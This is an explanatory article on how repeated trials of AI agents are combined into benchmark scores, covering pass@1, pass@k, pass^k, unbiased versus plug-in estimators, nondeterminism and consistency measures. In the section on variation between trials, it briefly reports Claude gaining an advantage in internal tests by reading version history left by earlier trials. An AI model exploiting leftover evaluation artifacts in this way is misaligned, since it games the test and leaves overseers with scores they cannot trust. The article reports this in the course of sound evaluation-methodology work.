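# Combining repeated trials and multi-step tasks into a score for AI agents

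## Tasks, trials and success probabilities

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it act. It can run commands, open files, click through web pages or query a database, read the results, and continue for many steps. Developers and outside evaluators measure agents on benchmarks, which are fixed collections of tasks with rules for judging the results, and they usually publish the outcome as a single percentage. The same agent may succeed at a task once and fail at it an hour later, a long task has many steps that can go wrong, and the tasks in a benchmark differ widely in difficulty. Whoever reports the score has to choose how to combine results across attempts, steps and tasks, and several reasonable choices lead to different numbers.

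Testing an agent also involves more than testing a language model alone. In their survey *Evaluation and Benchmarking of LLM Agents*, Mohammadi, Li and colleagues (2025) compare testing a model to examining an engine, and testing an agent to assessing the whole car under various driving conditions.

### One task from start to verdict

SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 tasks taken from real problem reports on GitHub, a site where programmers store and discuss code. One task, django-9296, concerns Django, a Python toolkit for building websites. Django's Paginator component splits a long list into pages. The task is to let programmers loop over those pages directly, which requires adding a short method in the right place in the right file.

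A *task* is one such problem, with a fixed starting state and a rule for judging the result. Here the starting state is a copy of Django's code without the new method, and the text of the request. Other benchmarks package their tasks similarly. According to Epoch AI, a task in Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, is a folder containing an instruction, an isolated software environment and a test script.

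A language model on its own only produces text. The *scaffold*, or harness, is the software that gives the model tools, runs the commands it writes, returns the results to it and limits how long the process can run. An *agent* is the model and the scaffold together. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that evaluating an agent means evaluating both working together, so the same model in a different scaffold is, for measurement, a different agent.

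A *trial* is one attempt by the agent at one task, normally from a fresh start. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran many trials at each SWE-bench Verified task and published excerpts from two at the Django task, both with the open model Qwen3-32B in a deliberately simple scaffold. Each trial proceeds in steps. At every step the model receives the record so far and writes a response, which may include reasoning and a call to a tool; the environment then returns the result of that call. An early step might search the code for the word "Paginator", and a later one might edit a file. The *trajectory* is the full sequence, which Bjarnason and colleagues write as

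trajectory = C₁ ⊕ G₁ ⊕ R₁ ⊕ G₂ ⊕ R₂ ⊕ … ⊕ G_K ⊕ R_K

where C₁ is the opening set of instructions, G_k is what the model writes at step k, R_k is what the environment returns, K is the number of steps, and ⊕ means "followed by". The formula fits scaffolds that only ever add to the record. Many production systems shorten or summarise older material as they go, and the study left those out.

When the agent stops, a *grader* decides whether the trial succeeded. The grader can be a test, a program, another language model or a person. SWE-bench Verified uses automated tests. The agent's change must make the failing tests pass without breaking the ones that passed before. In the first of the two Django trials, the agent found the right file but put the method in the wrong place, which broke the file's syntax, and the trial failed. In the second, the agent searched more widely, found the correct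 place and passed.

Graders of this kind check the state of the environment rather than what the agent claims about it. For example, when an agent says it has booked a flight, Anthropic's engineers define the outcome as whether the reservation exists in the database. "Success" always means success according to a particular grader, and the grader can be wrong. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in an airline's policy that served the customer better than the expected solution, but failed the task as written.

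### The table of tasks and trials

Suppose an evaluator gives an agent four tasks and five trials at each. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, arrange such data with one column per task and one row per repeated attempt. With invented results, where 1 is a success and 0 a failure, the table might look like this:

| | Task A | Task B | Task C | Task D | Score of the run |
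|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trial 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Trial 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Trial 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Trial 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Trial 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Success rate | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.00 | **0.45** |

Each row is a *benchmark run*, one pass through all the tasks with one trial per task.

The evaluator combines numbers at three places in this table. Inside each cell, the grader reduces a whole trajectory of perhaps hundreds of steps to a single digit. Anthropic's guide lists three options for the grader's rule: requiring every check to pass, requiring the weighted checks to add up to a threshold, or a mixture of the two. Down each column, the trials at one task are averaged to give that task's success rate, which for task B is 3/5 = 0.60. Across the bottom, the tasks' success rates are averaged to give a benchmark score of (1.00 + 0.60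 + 0.20 + 0.00)/4 = 0.45.

Averaging the five run scores in the right-hand column also gives 0.45. With plain averages, the order makes no difference if every task has the same number of trials, but it matters if the numbers differ. If an agent succeeds in 9 of 10 trials at one task and fails both trials at another, the average of the two success rates is (0.90 + 0.00)/2 = 0.45. Pooling all the trials gives 9/12 = 0.75, because the task with more trials gets five times as much weight.

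According to Bjarnason and colleagues, most researchers run the agent once per task and report the fraction of runs that succeeded, so their results cover only one row of the table. In the invented table, the success rate in that row could have been 0.25 or 0.75.

### Why identical trials end differently

The most familiar cause of variation between trials is deliberate random sampling. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each position, it produces a probability for every possible next token, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls the draw. Higher values make less likely tokens come up more often, and at zero the software always takes the most likely token, which is called greedy decoding.

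Trials can differ even at temperature 0, which should make them identical. Both Django trials ran at temperature 0, and their first 93 tokens were the same. At the 94th, one continued with a sentence about searching for the Paginator class and the other with a sentence about checking the Django source code. Their first search commands then differed, so the environment returned different results, and the model worked from a different history at every later step. For DeepSWE-preview, another model in the study, temperature 0 delayed the split but didn't prevent it. The median pair of trials diverged at token 56, compared with token 5 at the usual temperature.

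The remaining differences come from rounding. Computers store numbers to limited precision, so the order of additions can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. A server running a language model processes many users' requests together in batches, and the batch size affects the order in which the server adds numbers. Batch size depends on how busy the server is, which the user can't control. When two candidate tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny rounding difference can change which one ranks first.

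Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, traces most of the effect to this cause and tests the explanation. The researchers sent a model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different texts. All the responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 began to give Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". When the researchers swapped in routines whose order of addition does not depend on batch size, all 1,000 responses were identical. The new routines were slower. In a separate timing test, a job that took 26 seconds with the original routines took 42 with the faster of the two replacement versions.

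Changing the hardware or number format has a similar effect. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that greedy outputs varied with the type and number of graphics processors and with the batch size. In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) kept the hardware fixed and still got different outputs from the same model and prompt when they switched between two common 16-bit number formats.

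An agent's environment adds randomness beyond that of the model itself. Programs run out of memory, connections stall, and services respond more slowly at busy hours. In Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026), engineers ran Terminal-Bench 2.0 under several memory and processor limits. Under the strictest, which killed a trial's environment as soon as it exceeded its allotment, 5.8% of tasks ended in infrastructure errors, compared with 0.5% with no cap. The engineers also noticed that success rates varied with the time of day, probably because of network traffic, though they did not measure this formally. In customer service benchmarks such as τ-bench, a second language model plays the customer, and its messages can also vary. A language model used as a grader may even return different verdicts on the same work.

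An evaluator would want to keep some of this variation, since a deployed agent will also meet slow servers and unpredictable customers. But the evaluator has to prevent one trial from affecting the next. In some of Anthropic's internal tests, Claude gained an advantage by reading the version history left by earlier trials. When trials share leftover files like these, or a memory shortage hits several at once, they are no longer independent evidence.

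### The success probability behind the success rate

Because trials vary, an agent's ability to do a task is described by a *success probability*, the chance that it succeeds in one trial, rather than by a yes or no. Milletarì and Kundu treat this as a fixed but unknown number, so repeating a trial can change the outcome but not the probability. It applies to the whole combination of model, scaffold, settings, environment and grader, so changing any of these can change the probability.

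Terminal-Bench's version numbers reflect that dependence. When the maintainers change the tasks, the tools or the agent's time and memory limits, the first digit goes up and evaluators must run all trials again. If only the grader changes, the second digit goes up and evaluators only need to regrade existing trials.

*Pass@1* is the average success probability over the tasks of a benchmark. With M tasks and success probabilities ρ₁ to ρ_M,

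pass@1 = (ρ₁ + ρ₂ + … + ρ_M)/M.

Evaluators don't observe the ρs, so they estimate each one by the success rate c/n, where c is the number of successes in n trials. The 0.45 in the table is therefore an estimate of pass@1, although published work commonly uses the same name for the estimate and the true value.

For a single task, the observed success rate can be very far from the success probability. If trials are independent and the success probability is ρ, the chance of exactly 3 successes in 5 trials is 10 × ρ³ × (1 − ρ)². This chance is highest at ρ = 0.6, where it is 35%, so 0.6 is the best single guess for task B. But it is still 13% for ρ = 0.3 and 20% for ρ = 0.8, so the result would not be surprising with either value. The usual exact 95% confidence interval excludes only values of ρ that would make a result this high or this low very unlikely. Here it covers most of the possible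 range, from about 0.15 to 0.95.

Scores of 0 out of 5 and 5 out of 5 are easier to misread because they look conclusive. An agent with a success probability of 0.2 fails all five trials in 0.8⁵ = 33% of cases, and one with a probability of 0.8 succeeds in all five equally often. Task D may be one that the agent solves occasionally. It may also be broken. Anthropic's engineers advise that when a leading model scores zero over many trials, a faulty task or grader is the more likely explanation.

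Averaging over many tasks removes much of this luck, but the result then depends on which tasks are chosen. Milletarì and Kundu give the example of an agent that succeeds with probability 0.2 on one kind of task and 0.8 on another. If three quarters of the work is of the first kind, its overall success probability is 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.35. A benchmark with one task of each kind would estimate it as 0.50. NIST, the US standards institute, separates accuracy on a particular fixed benchmark from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions, since a single published figure could mean either.

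### What a score may have to answer

Pass@1 is the probability that the agent will succeed on its next attempt at a task picked at random from the benchmark. It is the right measure for someone who will give the agent a job once and accept the result. People also use benchmarks to answer other questions, which require different calculations from the same table.

One question is whether the agent can do a task at all. This matters when the agent can easily retry and somebody can recognise a good result, as when a programmer generates ten candidate repairs and keeps whichever passes the tests. In the invented table, the agent solved three of the four tasks at least once. Another question is whether the agent will succeed every time, which a company needs to know before it lets an agent handle refunds unsupervised. Only on task A did the agent succeed in all five trials. Pass@k measures the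 first kind of success and pass^k the second. Anthropic's engineers say that as agents improve, tasks that once tested whether an agent could do something become tests of whether it still does so reliably.

A table of successes and failures also leaves out how much of a long task the agent completed before it failed. A support agent that identifies the problem and verifies the customer but doesn't issue the refund gets a 0, the same as one that goes wrong at the first message. A grader that awards partial credit would fill the cells with fractions instead. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on office work in commercial web software, scores its tasks this way. On one expense-reimbursement task, a Qwen model earned 0.80 in one trial and 0.10 in another. A grader that required every check to pass would have given both trials a 0.

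## Success at least once and success every time

An agent that succeeds at a task with probability ρ fails with probability 1 − ρ. If its trials are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − ρ)^k, and in every other case at least one succeeds. For a single task, therefore,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − ρ)^k.

The probability that all k trials succeed is

pass^k = ρ^k.

At k = 1 both formulas reduce to ρ. They move apart quickly as k grows:

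| Success probability ρ | pass@5 | pass^5 | pass^20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 41% | 0.001% | about 0 |
| 0.50 | 97% | 3% | 0.0001% |
| 0.80 | 99.97% | 33% | 1% |
| 0.95 | almost 100% | 77% | 36% |
| 0.99 | almost 100% | 95% | 82% |

Pass@5 separates weak agents from middling ones, but it is nearly the same for agents with success rates of 0.80 and 0.99. Pass^20 is close to zero for any agent that fails at least a fifth of the time and varies widely among agents that rarely fail.

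### From code generation to customer service

Pass@k comes from research on program generation, where another candidate program is easy to produce and tests can check it. *SPoC* (Kulal, Pasupat and colleagues, 2019) describes a system that translated pseudocode into working programs. The system solved 25.6% of the problems with its top candidate alone and 44.7% when it could search through alternatives using up to 100 compilations. *Knowledge Transfer for Pseudo-code Generation from Low Resource Programming Language* (2023) reuses this measure and calls it the success rate at B, where B is the number of times the system may compile and test a program. The attempts in *SPoC* were not independent, because the search used compiler errors from failed candidates to decide what to change next.

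The modern version of pass@k comes from *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), in which Chen, Tworek and colleagues introduced OpenAI's Codex model and credited the metric to the SPoC team. They tested Codex on HumanEval, a set of 164 hand-written Python problems with an average of 7.7 tests each, and drew independent samples for each problem. Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one sample and 70.2% with 100.

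The problems varied widely in difficulty for the model. Chen and colleagues give single-sample success probabilities of 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005 for three of them. With 100 independent samples, the first two are almost certain to count as solved, and the third has a 39% chance (1 − 0.995^100).

Yao, Shinn and colleagues introduced pass^k in *τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark for customer service agents in two domains, retail and airline bookings. *MUA-RL* (2025) describes each domain as having its own databases and tools, with tasks that require several turns of conversation, tool use and confirmation from the user. In customer service, nobody runs the agent five times on one customer's refund and keeps the best result. Many customers also make similar requests, so an agent that handles such a request correctly only some of the time will fail some of them.

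### Estimating both measures from a limited number of trials

The simplest way to measure pass@k is to run k trials of each task and count the tasks with at least one success. Chen and colleagues warn that this estimate can have high variance. They instead generated n = 200 samples per problem and used all of them to estimate pass@k for values of k up to 100.

The method relies on counting groups. Write C(a, b) for the number of ways to choose b items from a, which is zero when b is larger than a. Among n trials there are C(n, k) different groups of k trials. If c of the n trials succeeded, then n − c failed, and C(n − c, k) of the groups contain only failures. The remaining groups contain at least one success, so

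estimated pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k).

Similarly, C(c, k) of the groups contain only successes, which gives

estimated pass^k = C(c, k)/C(n, k).

Both estimators are unbiased, meaning that they would average out to the true value over many repetitions of the whole evaluation. The trials in any group of k different trials are independent, so all k succeed with probability ρ^k. Averaging over all the groups keeps that expected value the same and makes the result vary less by chance.

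Take n = 10 trials with c = 3 successes, and let k = 2. There are C(10, 2) = 45 pairs of trials. Of these, C(7, 2) = 21 contain two failures and C(3, 2) = 3 contain two successes. The estimates are therefore

pass@2 = 1 − 21/45 = 0.533 and pass^2 = 3/45 = 0.067.

The *plug-in* estimate is a shortcut that puts the observed success rate, 3/10, directly into the definitions. It gives 1 − 0.7² = 0.51 for pass@2 and 0.3² = 0.09 for pass^2.

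The two methods differ because the plug-in calculation can use the same trial twice. The counting method draws a success with probability 3/10 and then another from the remaining trials with probability 2/9. The plug-in method uses 3/10 both times, as though it had put the first trial back before drawing again. It can therefore count one success or one failure twice, which makes matching pairs look more common than they are. As a result, pass^2 comes out too high, and pass@2, which is one minus the chance of two failures, comes out too low. Milletarì and Kundu make the same point about pass^k, noting that a reused trial is no substitute for a new one.

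Over many evaluations, the plug-in estimate of pass^2 averages ρ² + ρ(1 − ρ)/n, which is too high by ρ(1 − ρ)/n. With ρ = 0.3 and n = 10, it averages 0.111 when the true value is 0.09. For the same ρ and n, the plug-in estimate of pass@2 is too low, averaging 0.489 when the true value is 0.51.

The bias shrinks as the number of trials grows. *Pass@k vs Pass^k* (2025), a short online guide, gives the example of a flight-rebooking agent with 70 successes in 100 trials. It uses the counting formula for pass@3, which gives 97%, and the plug-in formula for pass^3, which gives 34.3%. The counting formula would have given 33.9% for pass^3, so the choice of formula hardly matters in this case.

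The choice of estimator matters a great deal when k is close to n. In *AgentWorld* (2026), an agent with 8 successes in 10 trials has an estimated pass^8 of C(8, 8)/C(10, 8) = 1/45, or 2.2%, while the plug-in estimate is 0.8^8 = 17%. The 2.2% comes from an unbiased estimator, but it is weak evidence about one agent, because the same formula would have given 0 with 7 successes, 20% with 9 and 100% with 10. An unbiased estimator can be far off in any single evaluation, so error bars have to reflect its variance.

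Both formulas also depend on how the evaluator ran the trials. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) states the condition as exchangeability, meaning that the order of the trials carries no information. This holds when earlier attempts don't change the outside world for later ones. If an agent finds files from its previous attempt, the condition is violated and groups of k trials no longer represent k fresh starts. The formulas also apply only up to k = n, the number of trials run. Estimates for larger k need a further assumption about the success probabilities.

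### Calculate for each task, then average

To score a benchmark with many tasks, the evaluator should calculate pass@k or pass^k for each task and then average the results. Calculating either metric from the benchmark's average success rate can give a different answer.

Agent A succeeds half the time on every task. Agent B always succeeds on half of the tasks and never on the rest. Both have a pass@1 of 50%. With five trials per task, the results are:

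| | pass@1 | pass@5 | pass^5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 50% | 97% | 3% |
| Agent B | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Agent A almost always succeeds at least once in five trials and almost never succeeds in all five, while agent B scores 50% on both measures. Putting the agents' shared average of 50% into the formulas gives 97% and 3% for both, which is correct for A but badly wrong for B.

The same problem arises in less extreme cases. In the previous section's invented table, four tasks had 5, 3, 1 and 0 successes in five trials, for an average success rate of 0.45. The counting formula gives pass^2 values of 1, 0.3, 0 and 0 for these tasks, which average 0.325, whereas squaring the average success rate gives 0.2025. For pass@2, the per-task values average 0.575, whereas calculating 1 − (1 − 0.45)^2 from the average success rate gives 0.6975.

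For the true success probabilities, the error always runs in the same direction. For any set of them,

mean of ρ^k ≥ (mean of ρ)^k.

For k > 1, pass^k equals the average success probability raised to the power k only if every task has the same success probability. Pass^2, for example, is the square of the average success probability plus the variance of the success probabilities across tasks. Agent A has zero variance and a pass^2 of 0.25, while agent B has a variance of 0.25 and a pass^2 of 0.5. By contrast, pass@k is at most the value its formula gives for the average success probability, because extra trials don't help on tasks that the agent always or never solves.

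*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) proves a more general form of the inequality, for trials that share a hidden condition affecting their chance of success, such as the choice of task or an overloaded server. The paper proposes treating a large gap between the two sides as a warning that the trials do not behave like repeated draws with one common success probability.

In *WRIT*, Gu, Han and Zhou (2026) trained a small model on synthetic customer service conversations and ran it four times on each of 164 tasks from τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. Its pass@1 was 68.0% and its pass^4 was 45.7%. If every task had been equally hard for the model, pass^4 would have been about 0.68^4 = 21%. The measured value was higher because the model's successes were concentrated on tasks that it solved every time.

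The two orders of calculation also describe different situations. The mean of ρ^k is the probability of k successes in a row when someone picks one task at random and gives it to the agent k times. The k-th power of the mean is that probability when each attempt is at a new task picked at random. The rebooking guide gives 34.3% as the chance that an agent handles three consecutive requests correctly. If three customers bring unrelated requests, raising the average to the third power is the right calculation, but the result is not pass^3. Agents A and B each have a 3% chance of getting five unrelated requests in a row right, and their chances differ only when the same task is repeated.

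### Twenty trials at each of 507 business tasks

The largest of these comparisons uses Thinkingbox, a benchmark of 507 office and customer service tasks from a group at Microsoft. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) ran 18 models 20 times on each task, or 10,140 trials per model. The tasks are set in five fictional organisations: an online shop, a hotel group, a car insurer, and the internal support desks of a bank and a consulting firm.

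In one task, a bank employee with read-only access to an administration tool asks for permission to make changes. The bank's policy requires the agent to treat this as a new access request. In a failed trial, the agent tried to grant the new permission directly, received an error because the employee already had access to the tool, and did not recover.

Each trial starts from the same database in an isolated session, so earlier trials cannot affect it. A second language model, GPT-5.4-mini, plays the user and reveals further details only when the agent asks. When the conversation ends, a program compares the database with the expected result to find missing, wrong or extra changes. For 30 of the tasks, a language model also checks that the agent's final message has a required property. A trial succeeds only if it passes every check.

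The paper first appeared in August 2026. A later revision, which cites web pages accessed on 25 September, gives the following results for six of the models. The last column is calculated from the revision's task counts.

| Model | pass@1 | pass@20 | pass^20 as reported | Tasks solved in all 20 trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.50% | 79.09% | 47.53% | 241 (47.5%) |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.36% | 91.12% | 30.62% | 128 (25.2%) |
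| GPT-6 Astra | 58.31% | 71.01% | 46.89% | 231 (45.6%) |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.37% | 93.89% | 17.60% | 68 (13.4%) |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.70% | 89.35% | 10.93% | 38 (7.5%) |
| GPT-5.2 | 46.28% | 84.81% | 11.75% | 44 (8.7%) |

GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 are close to real examples of agents B and A, respectively. Their pass@1 scores are within one percentage point of each other. Of the 507 tasks, Astra solved 231 every time, 129 some of the time, and 147 never. Kimi-K3 solved 408 some of the time. Kimi-K3 therefore ranks first of all 18 models on pass@20 and sixth on pass^20, while Astra ranks eleventh on pass@20 and second on pass^20. The two models' 95% confidence intervals are far apart on both measures, so the reversal is unlikely to be due to luck.

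The pass^20 column needs a correction, however. With 20 trials per task, there is only one group of 20, so the unbiased estimate is the share of tasks with 20 successes. For GPT-5.2 that is 44/507 = 8.7%. The paper reports 11.75% because Li and colleagues used the plug-in estimator, which gives partial credit to tasks with fewer than 20 successes. A task with 19 successes counts as 0.95^20 = 0.36 of a task, and one with 18 counts as 0.12.

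They chose the plug-in estimate deliberately, because the unbiased estimate for a task is zero whenever the number of successes is below k, which makes weak models indistinguishable on hard tasks. Grok-4.3, for example, failed every task at least once in 20 trials, yet its reported pass^20 is 0.72%. However, the plug-in estimate has a large upward bias for tasks that an agent usually but not always solves. With ρ = 0.9, the true pass^20 is 12%, and the plug-in estimate from 20 trials averages 26%.

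Claude Opus 5 appears to be an exception. Its reported 47.53% is 241/507, the unbiased value, although according to the paper the column uses the plug-in formula. A plug-in score would normally be higher, as it is for the other models in the table. The main reversals remain when every model is scored with the unbiased measure, and Opus 5 still leads Astra, by 47.5% to 45.6%. Further down, Claude Opus 4.6 overtakes Kimi-K3 with 70 fully solved tasks to 68, but that difference is too small to mean much.

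Pass^20 is also sensitive to failures that have little to do with the model. The team counted service errors and other technical faults as failed trials. In a sample of 9,157 conversations that it audited for a different purpose, 63 (0.7%) had ended in technical errors. If these errors occurred independently at that rate, an agent that never made a mistake would pass 20 trials in a row only 87% of the time. The same errors would lower its pass@1 by less than one percentage point.

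### Which measure fits which use

Pass@k describes a situation where the agent can try again and a person or program can recognise a correct result. Chen and colleagues compare it to an oracle that knows the tests and picks the best of k samples. In their experiments, a version of Codex with extra training solved 37.7% of the HumanEval problems with a single sample. With 100 samples, it solved 77.5% when the tests were used to choose among them, but 44.5% when it had to submit the sample to which the model assigned the highest average probability per token. Without the tests, the gain from extra samples fell from almost 40 percentage points to about 7.

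For business agents, recognising a correct result can be just as hard. Li and colleagues examined 79,853 failed trials from 12 models. In 67% of them, the agent had changed the database, its last tool call had returned no explicit error, and the conversation had ended normally. An observer who saw only those signals would have accepted the work. Kimi-K3's pass@20 of 93.89% shows that the model can find a correct solution to almost every task, but a company could obtain that success rate only if it had a checker as good as the benchmark's and could undo each failed attempt before the next one, as a benchmark can by restoring its database. The company may not be able to take back a refund paid to the wrong customer.

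Pass@k is still useful for finding out what a model can do at all, for example before and after training. Milletarì and Kundu used Thinkingbox to compare Qwen3.8-27B with a version trained further by reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. Pass@1 rose from 51.7% to 60.8%. At k = 5 and k = 20, the differences in pass@k were too small to distinguish from zero, while the estimates of pass^k improved. The training seems to have made the model more dependable on tasks it could already solve sometimes, without enabling it to solve many new ones.

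The best settings also depend on the measure. Chen and colleagues found that the best temperature for one of their smaller models was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100. A higher temperature makes sampling more random, so each attempt is slightly worse but the set of attempts is more varied. Variety raises pass@100 because one success is enough. A developer who tunes an agent for pass@k may therefore make it less reliable on the first try.

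Pass^k suits work in which the same task recurs and every failure has consequences. Its weakness is that it depends heavily on k. If an agent's success probability on a task is below 1, its pass^k on that task falls towards zero as k grows. An agent with a success probability of 0.95 on every task has a pass^4 of 81% and a pass^20 of 36%. The 45.7% that Gu and colleagues report for four trials is therefore not directly comparable with the 47.5% that Claude Opus 5 achieved over twenty, because twenty trials are a much stricter test and the benchmarks differ.

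In both studies, k was the number of trials that the researchers had run. Deriving k from the intended use would be more informative. Suppose a company wants an agent to carry out the same payroll procedure every month and asks how likely it is to get through a year without a failure. Then k = 12. A success probability of 0.95 gives a 54% chance of a year without failures, and 0.99 gives 89%. To reach 90%, the agent would need about 0.991. A company that plans to check every payroll run anyway has less reason to care about a year without failures than about how often it will have to correct something, which is what pass@1 measures.

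There are good reasons to keep pass@1 as the main figure. Milletarì and Kundu argue that users want an agent to solve their problem without having to ask repeatedly, so single-attempt success is a central measure of practical performance. Pass@1 also requires no choice of k. Multiplying it by the number of jobs gives the expected number of successes, even if the successes are unevenly spread. Neither pass@20 nor pass^20 can be used this way. Kimi-K3 scores 93.89% on pass@20 and 17.60% on pass^20, and a company that gives each task to the agent once would make very different staffing plans from the two scores, both of them wrong.

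The main objection to pass@1 is that it gives agents A and B the same score when their value may be very different. Agent B's failures are predictable. Once a company learns which half of the tasks agent B cannot do, it can give those to people and leave the rest to the agent. Agent A could fail on any task at any time, so someone has to check all its work. But if checking is quick and automatic, as it often is in programming, agent A is the better choice, because it will eventually solve almost every task.

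Evaluators usually run each task once, which is enough for an unbiased estimate of pass@1 but not enough to tell whether an agent is closer to A or to B. Bjarnason and colleagues point out that researchers also rarely say how many runs they used to calculate pass@1. Milletarì and Kundu recommend reporting pass@1, pass@k and pass^k together. Once an evaluator has run several trials per task, they can use the same trials to calculate all three measures and to count the tasks that the agent solved always, sometimes and never.

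## Other measures of consistency between trials

Pass@k requires at least one success in k trials, and pass^k requires all k to succeed. Someone who uses an agent to sort incoming documents may want something in between, such as an agent that handles each kind of document correctly at least three times in four. Some measures set a target like this, while others quantify how much an agent's results vary without setting a target.

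### Success in a set share of trials

G-Pass@k is the probability that at least a share τ of k trials at a task succeed, averaged over tasks. The estimate comes from counting groups of trials, as it does for pass@k. With c successes in n trials, and m equal to τk rounded up,

estimated G-Pass@k = [C(c, m) × C(n − c, k − m) + … + C(c, k) × C(n − c, 0)] / C(n, k).

The terms in the brackets are the numbers of groups with exactly m successes, m + 1 successes, and so on up to k.

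Suppose an agent succeeds in 7 of 10 trials, and k = 4. Of the 210 groups of four trials, 7 contain one success, 63 contain two, 105 contain three and 35 contain four. G-Pass@4 is therefore 203/210 = 0.97 for τ = 0.5 and 140/210 = 0.67 for τ = 0.75. For τ = 1 it is 35/210 = 0.17, the same as pass^4.

*Are Your LLMs Capable of Stable Reasoning?* (2024) made early use of the measure, applying it to language models solving maths problems rather than to agents. With 48 runs per model and k = 16, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 18.2% at τ = 0.5, 11.3% at τ = 0.75 and 4.5% at τ = 1. Yi-1.5-34B-Chat also scored 11.3% at τ = 0.75 but scored 6.0% at τ = 1, so whether the two models look equally stable depends on the threshold.

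*Majority-vote accuracy* is the success rate when the evaluator runs k trials and submits the most common final answer. Unlike pass@k, it doesn't assume that anyone can recognise a correct answer. If only two answers are possible, the correct one wins a vote of five trials with probability

10ρ³(1 − ρ)² + 5ρ⁴(1 − ρ) + ρ⁵.

This gives 68% for ρ = 0.6 and 32% for ρ = 0.4, so voting helps on tasks the agent usually gets right and hurts on the others. With more than two possible answers, the correct one only has to be the most common. If five trials give 12, 12, 7, 9 and 15, then 12 wins with two votes. But a mistake the agent repeats can outvote the correct answer.

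Voting works well for questions with short answers. It is harder to apply to agents that change their environment, because two correct fixes for the same bug rarely match line for line. The trials also have to run in separate copies of the environment, so that only the winning trial's changes take effect.

### Tasks with mixed outcomes

Another simple measure is the share of tasks on which the agent sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails. For one task and n trials, the chance of a mixed result is

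1 − ρⁿ − (1 − ρ)ⁿ.

In the invented table from the first section, two of the four tasks had mixed outcomes. Over a whole benchmark, the observed share of tasks with mixed outcomes is pass@n minus pass^n. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) ran an agent built on GPT-5 ten times on OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop computer tasks. The agent solved about 78% of the tasks at least once and about 36% every time, so about 42% had mixed outcomes.

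The share of tasks with mixed results grows with the number of trials. An agent with a success probability of 0.9 has an 18% chance of a mixed result in two trials and a 65% chance in ten. This measure can be used to compare two agents only if they had the same number of trials.

Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues also test whether a change to an agent or its instructions makes it more consistent. They compare the two settings task by task, since gains on some tasks can hide losses on others. McNemar's test uses only the tasks that enter or leave the group solved in every trial. If g tasks enter the group and l tasks leave it,

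χ² = (g − l)²/(g + l).

If the change had no effect, χ² would exceed 3.84 about 5% of the time. With 30 gains and 15 losses, χ² is 225/45 = 5.0, which is above that threshold. With 60 gains and 45 losses, the net gain is still 15 tasks, but χ² is 225/105 = 2.1, which is below it. Dividing the net gain by the number of tasks gives the change in pass^n, so the test checks whether luck could explain that change.

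McNemar's test ignores a task that improves from zero to two successes in three trials. The team therefore adds the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks tasks by how much their number of successes changed, then adds up the ranks of the tasks that improved. Suppose four tasks change by +1, +1, +2 and −1. The three changes of size 1 share the average rank of 2, and the change of size 2 has rank 4. The ranks of the improved tasks add up to 8 out of a possible 10.

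The two tests can disagree. In one experiment, with three trials per task, the team rewrote the OSWorld instructions to state more clearly what the grader would check. Kimi 2.5 solved a net 9 more tasks in all three trials, which was not statistically significant, but its average number of successes per task rose by a statistically significant 0.14. For GPT-5, the net gain was 48 tasks, and pass^3 rose from 45% to 58%. Part of these gains may not carry over to ordinary use, because the team wrote the clearer instructions using the grading scripts, which users don't have.

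Removing randomness from the models had less predictable effects. The team set the temperature to 0 and used routines that give the same result for any batch size. The number of tasks solved in all three trials rose by a net 20 for OpenCUA and 19 for UI-TARS-1.5, but fell by 20 for a small Qwen model. All three models still had a pass^3 well below their pass@1, so their results still varied between trials.

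### The intraclass correlation

Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, propose a measure that psychologists and medical researchers use to judge whether repeated measurements agree. The *intraclass correlation coefficient*, or ICC, is the share of the total variance that comes from differences between tasks:

ICC = σ_b²/(σ_b² + σ_w²).

Here σ_b² is the variance of the tasks' success rates, and σ_w² is the average variance among trials of the same task. In the invented table, the success rates of 1.00, 0.60, 0.20 and 0.00 have a variance of 0.197, and the average variance within tasks is 0.125. The ICC is 0.197/(0.197 + 0.125) = 0.61. Agent A from the previous section, which succeeds half the time on every task, has a true ICC of 0. Agent B, which always succeeds on half the tasks and never on the rest, has an ICC of 1.

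When each trial either succeeds or fails, the ICC adds no information beyond pass@1 and pass^2, because it can be calculated from them. It is the variance between tasks, pass^2 − (pass@1)², divided by the total variance, pass@1 × (1 − pass@1).

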